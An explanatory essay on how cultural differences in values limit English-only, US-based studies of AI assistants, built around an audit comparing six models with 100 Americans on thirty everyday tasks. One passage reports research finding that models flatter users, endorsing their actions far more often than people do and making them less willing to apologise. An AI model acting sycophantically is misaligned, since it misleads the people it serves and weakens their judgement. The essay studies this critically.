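# Cultural differences in human values and the limits of English-only, US-based studies of AI assistants

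## Values, culture and the problem of the narrow sample

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are computer programs that carry out requests made in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a system that developers train on enormous amounts of text so that it can produce text. People ask assistants to edit emails, plan trips, compare products and give advice. Many of these tasks have no single correct result, so doing them requires deciding what matters more.

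Researchers have begun to examine which values show in AI assistants' work and whether those values match the ones people hold. Many prompt the models in English and compare the answers with those of people in the United States. Most of the world's people live elsewhere and grew up speaking another language, so it is unclear which of these studies' conclusions hold more widely.

### Values that nobody mentions

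A value is a principle about what is good or important that guides a choice. In *Understanding values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) distinguishes values from norms and attitudes by how broadly they apply. A norm usually concerns a specific action or situation, such as leaving a tip after a meal, while a value such as security or tradition applies to many. People also rank their values, and because almost any action serves some values at the expense of others, their decisions depend largely on that ranking. They usually don't notice this because, according to Schwartz, people become aware of their values mainly when a choice brings two cherished values into conflict.

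Schwartz's theory has ten basic values, including self-direction, achievement, benevolence and conformity. Schwartz thinks the ten are likely to be universal because they help people cope with needs that arise everywhere: the body's needs, living with others and keeping a group alive. But people can rank the values differently. Two people who hold all ten can still disagree about taking a job far from their parents because one ranks self-direction higher.

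A value can guide how a task is done even when the request never mentions it. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) call such values implicit, and their audit of thirty everyday tasks includes many examples. If a user wants a fruit basket that costs $50 at a farmers' market and $45 at a chain store, the purchase will favour either supporting local growers or saving money, though the user mentioned neither. A ranking of unread emails has to place an invitation to coffee above or below a message from work. A list of ten famous Olympic swimmers has to include some countries and leave out others. An assistant asked to make an email sound more professional has to decide whether to keep a quotation from the Quran in the signature.

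*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) describes a college student who asks an AI assistant for career advice. Any useful answer gives some weight to financial security, personal fulfilment and family expectations, whether or not the student mentioned them. Huang and colleagues work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and define an AI value pragmatically, as any normative consideration that appears to influence a response to a subjective question. They infer these values from what the model writes and make no claim about its inner nature. The idea comes from economics, where "revealed preference" means inferring people's priorities from their choices. In this sense, an assistant "values thrift" if its answers tend to favour the cheaper option, whether or not it cares about money.

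A single choice is weak evidence of a value. An assistant might pick a chain store because it is cheaper, or because the user listed it first. Researchers therefore repeat a request many times and vary its wording.

### Culture, language and country

*Culture* is harder to define. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) follows a tradition in anthropology in defining it as the beliefs, values, traditions and practices of a specific group of people. This definition leaves open how much the group's members agree, and usually they disagree. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, therefore treat a culture's values as a distribution. People within a culture take many different stances on a topic, and cultures differ in the mix of stances. Some Danes oppose abortion, for instance, but the issue is much less contentious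 in Denmark than in the United States. Oh, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Culture is Everywhere*, make a similar point about gun control. Framing the debate around individual liberty is predominantly American, yet many Americans put public safety first.

Cultural situatedness is the claim that what people value, and how they apply those values, depends on the culture they live in. Because people within the same culture often disagree, it is best read as a claim about groups. A person's values can't be inferred from their nationality.

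Researchers cannot measure culture directly, so they use proxies, but they disagree about which proxy is most common. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) names country borders as the most popular choice in research on language technology. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, name language, at least for multilingual work. Language is practical, they explain, because every prompt is in some language, whereas the user's country, health system or beliefs appear only if somebody writes them in. Convenience seems to explain much of the reliance on such proxies. After reading more than 375 papers, Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026) concluded in *CultureMINE* that people who build cultural datasets rely more on coarse proxies like these than on established frameworks from social science.

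People who share a language may live in different countries and hold different values. Nigeria's official language is English, and an English prompt from Lagos can be word for word the same as one from Chicago. Bui and colleagues point out that the same Spanish question could come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in a village in Oaxaca, in southern Mexico, or an Argentine patient. These people differ in their beliefs about health and in the care they can get. Brazil and Portugal share Portuguese but show distinct patterns in value surveys, as Rystrøm and colleagues note. People who share a language can also apply different standards. Oh and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues (2024), in which annotators from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Singapore and South Africa disagreed significantly about what counts as hate speech.

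A single country can also have several languages, each with its own uses. Luxembourg has three official ones, and *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) describes how the country's institutions allow only French in legal matters, while in ordinary conversation the choice depends on who is talking to whom. "English-only" and "US-based" are therefore separate limits on a study. A researcher could remove one but not the other by recruiting Nigerians to answer in English or by prompting a model in Spanish on behalf of users in Texas.

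### The WEIRD problem

Psychologists faced the problem of narrow samples long before anyone tested a chatbot. In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) argued that most of what psychologists know about human behaviour comes from people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, which they called WEIRD. They cited a count of the subjects in leading journals of six branches of psychology between 2003 and 2007. Americans made up 68% of them, and 96% came from Western industrialised countries, which had only 12% of the world's population. The samples were narrow even within the United States, where 67% of those in the leading social psychology journal consisted entirely of undergraduates taking psychology courses.

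A researcher who finds a pattern in such students and then writes about "people" is assuming that other populations share it. Henrich and colleagues allow that this can be reasonable, given good evidence that populations vary little on the trait being studied, or given a sample near the middle of the human range. But they concluded from comparative experiments, on topics ranging from visual perception to fairness, that WEIRD subjects are often outliers.

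Henrich and colleagues expected humans in all societies to share a substantial part of their psychology, though readers sometimes take their argument to be that people differ deeply across societies. They objected that nobody could tell the shared part from the local part while nearly all the data came from one kind of society. They also took no position on why populations differ. Some differences are probably cultural, but others may come from the physical environment or from genes, so a gap between two countries does not by itself prove a cultural difference.

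The review covered things that psychologists had assumed to be universal. It left out personal values because researchers already expect these to vary and study them to find out how. Anyone who uses American answers as the standard for an AI assistant's values therefore has less excuse than those psychologists had.

This is a problem of external validity, the degree to which a study's result holds for people, places, languages or tasks it did not sample. In *External Validity*, Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021) divide it into generalisability and transportability. Generalisability concerns the step from a sample to the population it came from, say from a hundred American crowdworkers (people who do small paid jobs online) to American adults. Transportability concerns the step to a different population, such as adults in India, and is generally harder to establish. A good sample of Americans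 would help researchers generalise to American adults, but it would not by itself show whether the result holds for Indians.

Findley and colleagues want studies of the United States or France to face the same scrutiny as studies of Malawi or Myanmar, and say this is not the norm. They also insist that a result can be valuable without applying everywhere. They accept a finding from the United States that carries over to only two other countries, as long as the researchers say so, but few researchers do. Of the more than 1,000 social science articles that Findley and colleagues coded, about 65% mentioned external validity in some way, but very few discussed it separately.

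### Difference without relativism

Saying that values differ between cultures describes people. Moral relativism, in its best-known form, is the much stronger claim that no culture's values are better than another's. The American Anthropological Association took roughly that position in 1947, during the United Nations debate on universal human rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), in a version from June 2026, distinguishes the empirical claim that moral disagreement is widespread from the philosophical claim that moral judgements are true only relative to a group's standards. Philosophers generally agree that disagreement alone does not establish the philosophical claim, since two societies may disagree because one of them is wrong.

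Anyone asking whether an American result holds in another country needs to know what people there value, not whether they are right to value it. If parents in some society arrange their children's marriages, an American sample would be a poor guide to what people there would ask of an assistant, even if parents ought not to do this. Oh and colleagues make the same distinction when they write that noticing how standards of a good answer depend on culture does not require accepting every cultural norm.

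Cultural differences in values can be described without accepting the strong empirical thesis, found in the philosophical literature, that moral disagreements between societies are deep, widespread and much more significant than the agreements. Critics of that thesis have serious evidence. Versions of the Golden Rule appear in the *Analects* of Confucius and in Buddhist texts as well as in Western traditions, and societies that otherwise have little in common prohibit lying, stealing and killing. Critics also argue that many apparent disagreements come from applying a shared value in different circumstances.

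They may be right, but the narrow study would still have a problem. An American and a Japanese diner may both want to treat a waiter with respect. The American does this by adding about 20% to the bill, but in Japan, as Arunasalam and colleagues note, people consider a tip rude. A researcher who took the Japanese diner's lack of a tip for stinginess would miss that both diners hold the same value. Whether results hold in another country can depend as much on how people apply a value as on whether they share it.

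Experts disagree on how an assistant should handle such differences. Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether an assistant should give the same answer to a medical question in every language or adapt it to the culture. The anthropologists favoured adapting it, while the medical professionals and language-technology researchers were divided.

### Four ways a study can be narrow

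The most visible limit is who the participants are. Researchers can judge whether a model's answers are humanlike only by comparing them with a human baseline, which is made up of particular people's answers. If those people are all American crowdworkers, then "the model departs from people" means only that it departs from American crowdworkers.

Using only English prompts is a separate limitation, because a model may behave differently in Hindi and the researcher would not know.

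The choice of tasks can also introduce cultural bias. Oh and colleagues observe that sorting beer reviews into favourable and unfavourable is pointless where the law forbids alcohol, while evaluations rarely include polishing the English of non-native speakers, which millions of people need. Even a task that looks neutral, such as writing an email, can be affected. In Korea an email to a superior often opens with a seasonal greeting or a remark about the weather, which an evaluator with American habits might well mark down as padding. Picking tasks from records of real use does not fully solve the problem, because those records are also skewed. In WildChat, a collection of users' conversations with chatbots, 53.7% of the queries are in English and more than 40% of the IP addresses are in Western countries.

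The limit that readers notice least is the researchers' own background. Everyone who helped Arunasalam and colleagues compile their list of tasks was based in the United States, and they acknowledge that this probably influenced the tasks, the choice of values and how those values were interpreted. The values they looked for included environmentalism, privacy and diversity. A team in Jakarta might have looked for duty to parents or hospitality to guests. Their limitations section also openly acknowledges the other three limits, which is one reason the study makes a good test case.

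Widening a study in one of these respects does not widen it in the others. The restaurant bill example still describes an American situation when it is translated into Japanese. A study of Indian participants conducted in English includes only those who read English comfortably, and they may not resemble other Indians.

Not every limit affects every conclusion. The finding that a model spends less readily at farmers' markets than people do depends on which people the researchers asked. The finding that two models respond differently to the same English prompt involves no human baseline, and it should hold for that prompt whether the user is in Ohio or Lagos, as long as nothing reveals the user's location. It could still fail in another language or on a different task. Readers of English-only, US-based research therefore have to consider, for each conclusion, whether it depends on the people,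 the language, the tasks or the researchers' own outlook, and what happens to it when these change.

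## A US study of how assistants do everyday tasks

Arunasalam and colleagues gave AI models and people the same thirty everyday tasks to see which values the models showed and whether people would make similar choices. Most earlier research had asked models moral questions directly, often about grave matters such as lying or assisted suicide. The four researchers, from Florida International University, Purdue University and the University of Chicago, presented their results in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language technology.

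### Thirty tasks and seven values

Nobody had published a representative list of everyday tasks, so the researchers made their own. They gathered ideas from academic papers, how-to articles about ChatGPT and the top 500 threads on two Reddit forums, then brainstormed with a dozen colleagues. They kept thirty of more than fifty candidates. The tasks include choosing from a list, ranking, summarising, editing, doing sums and writing code. About two thirds are things anyone might ask for, and the rest belong to particular jobs, such as designing a survey or summarising an application.

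The researchers named the value they expected each task to draw out, using earlier research, theories such as Schwartz's and a political philosopher's advice. This gave them seven values. Diversity and inclusion got six tasks, as did community and religion. Financial priorities and multiculturalism got five each, and heterogeneity (variety in things like dialect and musical taste) got four. Privacy and environmentalism got only two each, which is weak support for any general claim about how much an assistant favors environmentalism.

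The details of a task matter as much as its subject. For the fruit basket, the researchers first tried three prices at the farmers' market, against $45 at the chain store. No model chose the market at $55. The main study used $50, so its result describes the models' willingness to pay an extra $5. With a different premium, the same models could have appeared to favor local growers more or less.

### Six models and a hundred Americans

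The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 from Meta, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google. In August and September 2024, they gave each model each task 100 times, clearing the history between runs. Models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

In September 2024 they also recruited 100 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each received $10 for a survey that took about an hour. Sixty-eight were white, and 59 had at least a four-year degree.

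A hundred people bring a hundred sets of priorities, whereas a hundred runs of one model show how much that model varies when it repeats a task with no information about the user. Comparing the two is still informative, but a model that does the task the same way every time will look different from any group of people who disagree.

### Telling a real difference from luck

For the 22 tasks with categorical answers, such as farmers' market or chain store, the researchers used Fisher's exact test. It gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if the groups had the same tendencies. For example, Claude chose the farmers' market 100 times out of 100, and the people chose it 76 times. If both had the same tendency, all 24 chain-store choices would come from the people by chance less than once in ten million tries.

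The other eight tasks produce numbers, such as a sum of money. For these, the researchers used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks the answers from all seven groups together and checks whether some groups rank higher than others. Because the test uses only the ranks, one extreme answer can't distort the result.

When either test showed a difference somewhere among the seven groups, the researchers compared the groups in pairs. Seven groups make 21 pairs, or 630 comparisons over thirty tasks. At the usual 5% threshold, about thirty of these would look significant by chance even if every group behaved identically. The researchers therefore applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, and stops accepting results at the first one that fails the threshold.

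### What the models and the people chose

All six models differed significantly from the people on 21 of the 30 tasks, and Claude differed on all 30. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 came closest to the people, and the study detected no significant difference on four tasks for each. Newer models were not closer. The study detected no significant difference on two tasks for GPT-4o and on one for Llama 3.1.

The models also differed from each other. On 27 tasks at least two of them diverged significantly, and on seven tasks every model differed from every other. Six of the tasks give a sense of the range:

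| What the researchers measured | 100 Americans | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a fruit basket at a farmers' market for $50, not at a chain for $45 | 76% | Claude 100%; the others 5% or less |
| Picking the flight with the lowest emissions, at a higher price | 28% | Claude and Llama 3.1 about 50%; the others 0% to 17% |
| Paying $15 for batteries, not $12.50, to avoid a shop that sells customer data | 70% | All 100% |
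| Gap between the average marks of two study groups | 6.2 points | GPT-4o 4.6; the others 17.2 to 28.0 |
| Keeping Pittsburgh slang when correcting a note's grammar | 76% | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 2 70% to 100%; Llama 3.1 6%; Claude and Gemini 0% |
| Keeping a Quran quotation when making an email more professional | 46% | Both GPT and both Llama models always or almost always; Claude 27%; Gemini 0% |

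The study group task shows the sharpest contrast in method. The prompt listed ten students with their midterm marks and requested two teams of five for a maths project. Most people mixed strong and weak students, as did GPT-4o. Among the other models, the gap between teams was as large as 28 points, which results from putting the five best marks in one team and the five worst in the other. At least one model therefore sorted the class completely by ability without being asked to.

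In the slang task, a parent writes to a babysitter using words such as "yinz" (you all) and "nebby" (nosy), and wants the message to "reflect proper grammar". Gemini and Claude removed the dialect every time. In the email task, a chief executive's Fourth of July greeting mentions hot dogs and closes with a line from the Quran about kindness. When the researchers replaced that line with quotations from other religions' texts, Claude was much more likely to keep the quotation for some religions than for others.

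### How much the differences mean

Models can differ significantly from people while still making the choice most people made. All six models always chose the shop that protects customers' data, which 70% of the people chose too. All six always recommended the train from New York to Boston, as 60% of the people did. These differences are significant because the models were unanimous and the people weren't. The models and the people disagreed more clearly on the businessperson's introduction. From a list of ten accolades, 68% of the people included at least one unrelated to work, such as volunteering at a homeless shelter, and no model ever did. These three tasks are the only ones on which the models didn't differ from each other.

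The battery result fits later evidence from a very different test. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave more than twenty models dilemmas in which an AI system must put one value above another. Judging by their choices, the developers' flagship models all ranked privacy first or second out of sixteen values. When asked directly, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both ranked it fourteenth. This supports Arunasalam and colleagues' decision to observe what models do instead of asking them what they value. However, the battery prompt made privacy explicit by describing one shop as more "privacy-protective", although the user hadn't asked for privacy.

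It is harder to say that a model has a general attitude to community. In the introduction task, the models ignored volunteering. But in the email task they often ranked personal messages such as a coffee invitation highly, which the people never did. Most models also mentioned a job applicant's volunteer work more often than the people did. If all these tasks measured one value, the models would have to give community both less and more weight than Americans do. Each result probably reflects, in part, habits specific to the task, such as keeping whatever is in a text when summarising it.

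One result may come from the English prompts. When asked which language a native Spanish speaker should learn next, more than half of the people said English, but the models never did, preferring Portuguese or French. The user was writing in English, so a model could reasonably assume that they already knew it. The same request in Spanish would not give that clue, so the gap might shrink or vanish.

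People also gave a wide range of answers, even within one country, and that range is the human baseline for these tasks. Their agreement on the 22 tasks with categories was 0.14 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement on the eight numerical tasks was 0.55 on a similar measure, a level the researchers call moderate.

### Rewording and reordering

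In April 2025 the researchers collected more answers from the models to see whether their methods had affected the results. They tested four kinds of change, each on two tasks. One change was to name a country in the prompt (the United States, Denmark or Japan).

Three new wordings of the prompts occasionally changed the results for GPT-3.5 and the two Llama models, but most outcomes stayed the same. Leaving out a request for extra information had a larger effect. When the prompt for famous Olympic swimmers no longer asked for their countries, the models favoured North Americans even more heavily.

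All six models chose substantially differently when the same options appeared in another order, and the researchers conclude that their three selection tasks (the fruit basket, the flight and the batteries) are highly sensitive to order. In the prompts they published, the farmers' market, the greenest flight and the privacy-protective shop all come first, so a model that tends to pick the first option would appear principled on all three tasks.

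That habit can't explain everything, since five models almost never chose the farmers' market even though it came first. The researchers also stress that no order brought the models' choices close to the people's, and that 19 of the 30 tasks had no ordered options but showed similar gaps. The conclusion that models and people differ is therefore better supported than any single percentage, such as how often Claude buys at the farmers' market, which describes only one layout of one prompt.

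### Why they asked only Americans

Arunasalam and colleagues deliberately limited the study to one country because values vary across cultures and they wanted to study a specific cultural context. Spreading their hundred participants over twenty countries would have left five people from each, too few to describe any of them. A gap between the models and such a mixed group would also have been hard to interpret, because the mixture might not resemble any real society. With only Americans, the researchers could at least say whose choices the models failed to match.

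The paper lists its English prompts, its American participants and the American team that created the tasks among its limitations. On language, it cites three earlier papers in which models behaved differently across languages and cultures. As an example of what an American team might overlook, it mentions that omitting a title such as "Dr." from an email is disrespectful in some regions and harmless in others.

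Other limits would apply in any country. The participants were a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit, and may not represent American adults. They were also spending imaginary money, and someone who picks the $50 fruit basket in a survey might buy the $45 one in a shop. The researchers acknowledge that the survey may have pushed people towards the options they thought most ethical by making it obvious which those were. The true American figure for the farmers' market could therefore be well below 76%, closer to the five models that rarely chose it and further from Claude.

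They want future work to include researchers and participants from many more regions, especially non-Western ones. They also want it to cover a much larger set of tasks and use records of real use in which people correct an assistant's choices.

### Fitting the user or the average

Arunasalam and colleagues think an assistant should follow its own user's preferences rather than copy the average American. If 60% of people would buy the greener product, they argue, an assistant should find out whether its user buys green products and act accordingly, not buy it 60% of the time. They suggest that assistants ask questions before starting a task and remember what they learn. In the study, only GPT-4o and Gemini asked any questions, and only occasionally, about the size of a tip or the user's interest in certain stocks.

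This view fits poorly with the study's own measure, which compares a model's mix of choices with the crowd's. Suppose an assistant knew nothing about its users and copied the crowd by choosing the farmers' market at random 76% of the time. It would satisfy about 64 of every 100 people (0.76 × 0.76 + 0.24 × 0.24 = 0.635). Claude, which always chose the market, would have satisfied 76, even though it differs from the crowd by the study's measure. The researchers are right that an assistant fitted to each user would reproduce the crowd's mix, but their prompts described no user, so no model could do this.

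Other researchers also define alignment by the individual. In *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant that turns down a student's request for a thesis extension because its user has refused such requests before. But this student has a family emergency, and the user would have said yes. The assistant followed the user's past decisions without accounting for the values behind them. Hegemann and colleagues built a 13-statement questionnaire for users to rate how well a system understands and acts on what matters to them. They point out that agreement with a population's answers doesn't show whether a particular user would feel understood.

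An alternative is to give a model values that a whole group can endorse. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had a chatbot interview a representative sample of 500 Americans about what should guide a model's answers to divisive questions, such as a request for advice about abortion. Participants then judged which of two values was wiser in a given situation, and 89% thought the resulting map of values was fair. A national sample is a more serious limit for this approach, because values collected to train a model would shape its answers to users everywhere, including in countries where nobody was interviewed.

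National averages would matter less if assistants learned enough about each user, but they would still matter for a new user's first request, when the assistant has to use a default. A default that suits three quarters of Americans may suit far fewer people elsewhere, and a study with only American participants can't show which defaults have this problem.

### Since the study

The models in the study are now out of date. Anthropic's *model deprecations* scheduled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's retirement for late October 2025, just before the researchers presented their results. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* reported in 2026 that GPT-4o was no longer available on any ChatGPT plan. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the thirty tasks on newer models. The old percentages may not carry over, since even within the study Llama 2 usually kept the Pittsburgh slang while its successor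 removed it 94% of the time.

Studies of newer models on other tasks have had mixed results. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared how people and models make risky choices. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest to the human answers, with a correlation of only 0.42 (1 would mean a perfect match). In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) found almost complete agreement on a different kind of test. They took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit, including one from a mother whose former partner planned to take their three-year-old to a new girlfriend's house. They had GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 write possible actions that each expressed one of Schwartz's ten values. Ten models, five American and five Chinese, and 47 people born and living in the United States then chose among four actions at a time.

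When Huang, Qin and colleagues counted how often each value won, the models' average profile correlated with the people's at 0.99, and every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or above. This doesn't necessarily contradict Arunasalam and colleagues, because the two studies measure different things. A correlation between profiles shows whether the same values tend to win over thousands of dilemmas, so it can be almost perfect even when a model and a person disagree about a particular dilemma. Comparing averages also hides the disagreement among people, whose individual profiles correlated with each other anywhere from −0.79 to 0.98.

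### Other studies with the same limits

Huang, Qin and colleagues chose Americans for much the same reason as Arunasalam's team, to keep cultural differences from complicating the comparison. They too list their mainly English tests and American participants as limitations and call for studies in several countries.

The same pattern appears in research on sycophancy, models' tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that eleven models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The human answers came from popular replies on Reddit and from professional advice columnists. In a footnote to the 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues acknowledged that these answers probably reflect American norms, and that ideal behaviour for a model would vary across cultures.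 If the human answers came from a society where people seldom criticise a stranger's conduct, the gap might be much smaller.

The published study also includes experiments with 2,405 participants, all US residents fluent in English. Those who received flattering answers about a conflict became more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Because Cheng and colleagues assigned the answers at random, this finding doesn't depend on Reddit users' ideas of good behaviour. But a US sample can't establish whether flattery has the same effect on people who grew up with other expectations about apology.

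A Reddit baseline has an American slant even when nobody restricts the sample. According to company figures cited in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), the site had 48.0 million daily users in the United States at the end of 2024 and 53.7 million in the rest of the world. Translating the posts may not remove the slant. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) used translated dilemmas from an English-language advice forum and lists as a limitation that they may still carry Western assumptions.

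Recruitment criteria often limit studies to English speakers in the US. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) tested whether pictures of a model's internal activity help people anticipate its behaviour. The researchers, at MIT, accepted only Prolific users who lived in the United States and were fluent in English. *Are We Aligned?* (2025) compared fifteen models' rankings of principles such as fairness and privacy with those of the US population and of people who work on AI.

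Researchers can at least test the language limit directly. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares models' estimates of everyday norms with survey answers from 90 societies. The survey was in local languages but the main prompts were in English, so the researchers repeated part of the comparison with prompts in local languages for 16 societies. Two of the four models then tracked the surveyed differences between societies more closely, and the other two did not.

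## When a result from one country holds in another

In their audit, Arunasalam and colleagues compared Americans' choices with models' answers to English prompts. Finding out whether the same gap exists in Japan would require checking both sides of that comparison, because Japanese people may choose differently from Americans, and the models may choose differently when the prompt is in Japanese.

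Suppose 70% of Americans pick some option and a model picks it 50% of the time, a gap of 20 points. The gap is the same in Japan if both figures are the same there. It is also the same if both are 30 points lower, at 40% and 20%, even though neither US figure is right for Japan. If 40% of Japanese people pick the option and the model still picks it 50% of the time, the model picks it 10 points more often than people do, instead of 20 points less often. If both figures are 40%, there is no gap. So evidence that a model behaves differently in another language doesn't show by itself that the gap changes, because its users' answers may differ by the same amount.

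A large gap between models and people can keep its direction through bigger changes in people's choices than a small gap can. Five of the six models bought the fruit basket at the farmers' market no more than 5% of the time, compared with 76% of the Americans. If those models behaved the same way in another country, the gap would reverse only if fewer than about 5% of people there chose the market. All six models always bought batteries from the shop that protects customers' data. If they also did so in other countries, they would choose that shop at least as often as people there, though the size of the gap would depend on the country.

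### Tips and dates

The restaurant task shows how much a ranking of models can depend on whose customs set the standard. The user has finished dinner with friends, and the bill is $320, or $352 with tax. The user asks for the grand total "with tip included". The Americans tipped 19.1% on average (standard deviation about 12 points), and every model's average tip was lower.

| Model | Average tip | Points below the Americans | Rank by closeness to 19.1% | Rank by closeness to no tip |
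|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18.9% | 0.2 | 1 | 6 |
| Llama 2 | 18.0% | 1.1 | 2 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15.6% | 3.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 15.3% | 3.8 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 6.0 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.0% | 10.1 | 6 | 1 |

The last column uses a custom of leaving no tip, as in Japan, and the order of the models reverses completely. Gemini is almost exactly right for Americans and furthest off for the Japanese. All six averages lie between 0% and 19.1%, so a model that is closer to one standard is further from the other. Any customary tip below about 11% gives the same reversed order, but at 15%, Llama 3.1 comes first and GPT-3.5 is last again.

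This is an illustration, not a finding about Japan. The prompt describes an American meal, with a bill in dollars and a tip the user takes for granted. A Japanese participant who read it in translation might well recognise the setting and add a 20% tip.

The researchers tried naming a country in the English prompt. Naming the United States raised the tips slightly, but they reported that all the models stayed well below the usual 20%, which is odd given Gemini's earlier average of 18.9%. Naming Denmark or Japan lowered the tips slightly, but not nearly enough for Japan, where the appropriate tip is nothing.

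The date task has a similar problem, though it doesn't presuppose an American setting. The user supplies five dates in mixed formats, including 13/08/2024 and 04/15/2024, and asks for them in one standard format. Seventy percent of the Americans put the month first, and Gemini and Llama 3.1 did so even more often. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude preferred to put the day first. That is wrong by American standards, but most countries write the day first, so these models' answers would match the custom in Britain or India better than those of Gemini and Llama 3.1. In Japan, where the year usually comes first, neither format would match the custom.

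A model could match British habits without having learned them. Three of the five dates in the prompt put the day before the month, if you count "26 August 2024", and the model may have followed the majority.

### Reweighting a result for another population

Researchers can sometimes estimate what a study would find elsewhere without repeating it. *External Validity: From Do-Calculus to Transportability Across Populations* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) works out when they can calculate the answer from data they already have. In its opening example, a trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect in each age group, and New Yorkers are older on average. If the treatment affects people of the same age equally in both cities, researchers can estimate its effect in New York by averaging the Los Angeles effects according to New York's mix of ages.

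Pearl and Bareinboim mostly discuss the effects of treatments, but they note that their method can also help carry ordinary statistical findings from one population to another. For a choice such as which flight to book, the simplest version is:

P\*(y) = Σ P(y | z) × P\*(z), summed over every value of z

Here y is the choice and z is a trait that influences it. P(y | z) is the share of people with that trait in the study country who make the choice. P\*(z) is the share of people in the new country who have the trait, and P\*(y) is the result the researchers want to know.

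In the audit, 28% of the Americans picked the flight with the lowest emissions. Suppose that 40% of Americans are concerned about the climate, and that 40% of concerned people and 20% of unconcerned people pick the greener flight. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the real total:

0.40 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.28

Now take a country where 70% of people are concerned. If concerned people there choose as concerned Americans do, and likewise for the unconcerned, the total rises to 34%:

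0.40 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.34

This would shrink the gap for some models and widen it for others, even if the models' choices stayed the same. Claude and Llama 3.1 picked the greener flight about half the time, so their gap would shrink from about 22 points to 16. Gemini and Llama 2 never picked it, so their gap would grow from 28 points to 34.

The direction of each gap would stay the same, however. The formula gives a weighted average of 20% and 40%, so its result must lie between them, whatever share of the population is concerned. The two models near 50% would always be above that result, and the other four, at 17% or less, would always be below it.

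This calculation assumes that P(y | z) stays the same, but culture may change that too. The new country might have just as many concerned people, but adults there might be under strong pressure to send spare money to their parents. If only 15% of the concerned and 10% of the unconcerned paid extra for the greener flight, the true figure would be 13.5% rather than the 34% the formula gave. A model that picks the greener flight 17% of the time would now pick it more often than people do. Poverty could have the same effect without any difference in values, if the extra fare cost several days' wages.

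Social discounting is people's tendency to sacrifice more for those they feel close to. Researchers had found it repeatedly, in several countries and laboratories. *Generalizability is not optional* reports on a typical social discounting experiment that a team adapted for places in Bangladesh and Indonesia where few people could read and resources were scarce. American participants still showed the pattern, but in the other two countries social distance had no independent effect on generosity. The team's checks suggested that problems with the method could not fully explain this. Reweighting the American results by how close people felt to each other would have given the wrong answer for Bangladesh and Indonesia, because closeness did not have the same effect there.

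The choice of trait matters as well. Pearl and Bareinboim change their example so that researchers record people's language skills instead of their age. Skill doesn't affect how people respond to the treatment, but it is correlated with age, which does. A New Yorker and an Angeleno with equal skills may differ widely in age and therefore respond differently. If New Yorkers learn languages younger and the two cities have the same mix of ages, the Los Angeles result already holds in New York, and reweighting it by skill would introduce an error. The recorded data look the same whether the cities differ in age or in how early people learn languages, so researchers need to know why the two populations differ as well as by how much.

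Concern about the climate could mislead in the same way. In one country it may mostly reflect people's politics, and in another their experience of floods. People in the two countries who give the same survey answer could then have quite different reasons for it and differ in their willingness to pay for a greener flight.

Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A study that only warns that values vary across cultures leaves out what would have to be the same for its result to hold elsewhere. Pearl and Bareinboim draw diagrams of what causes what and mark every point where two populations may differ. Where there is no mark, the researcher assumes that the populations are alike, and readers can dispute that assumption. If every point is marked, the populations share nothing that would justify applying a result from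 one to the other.

*A Causal Framework for Cross-Cultural Generalizability* (Deffner, Rohrer and McElreath, 2022) applies this kind of reasoning to research on behaviour across cultures. It uses simulated and real data to show how to project an estimate from one population to another, and how to represent the possibility that a measure works differently in different societies.

Researchers can measure the models' side of the gap, instead of calculating it, by running the prompt in Japanese and looking at the answers. This costs far less than recruiting Japanese participants.

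### When the same task measures something else

The formula also assumes that y means the same thing in both countries. Researchers call this condition measurement invariance, and it requires a question or task to measure the same thing in every group they compare. A 25% tip might be a sign of generosity in the United States but a sign of rudeness, or of not knowing the custom, in Japan, so researchers could measure tips exactly in both countries and still not learn which diners are more generous.

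The gap between a model's tips and people's tips can differ between countries in meaning as well as size. If the same percentage means different things in two countries, a model that tips 10 points less than people in one and 10 points more in the other isn't necessarily more generous in the second. It may just not have adjusted its tips to local custom.

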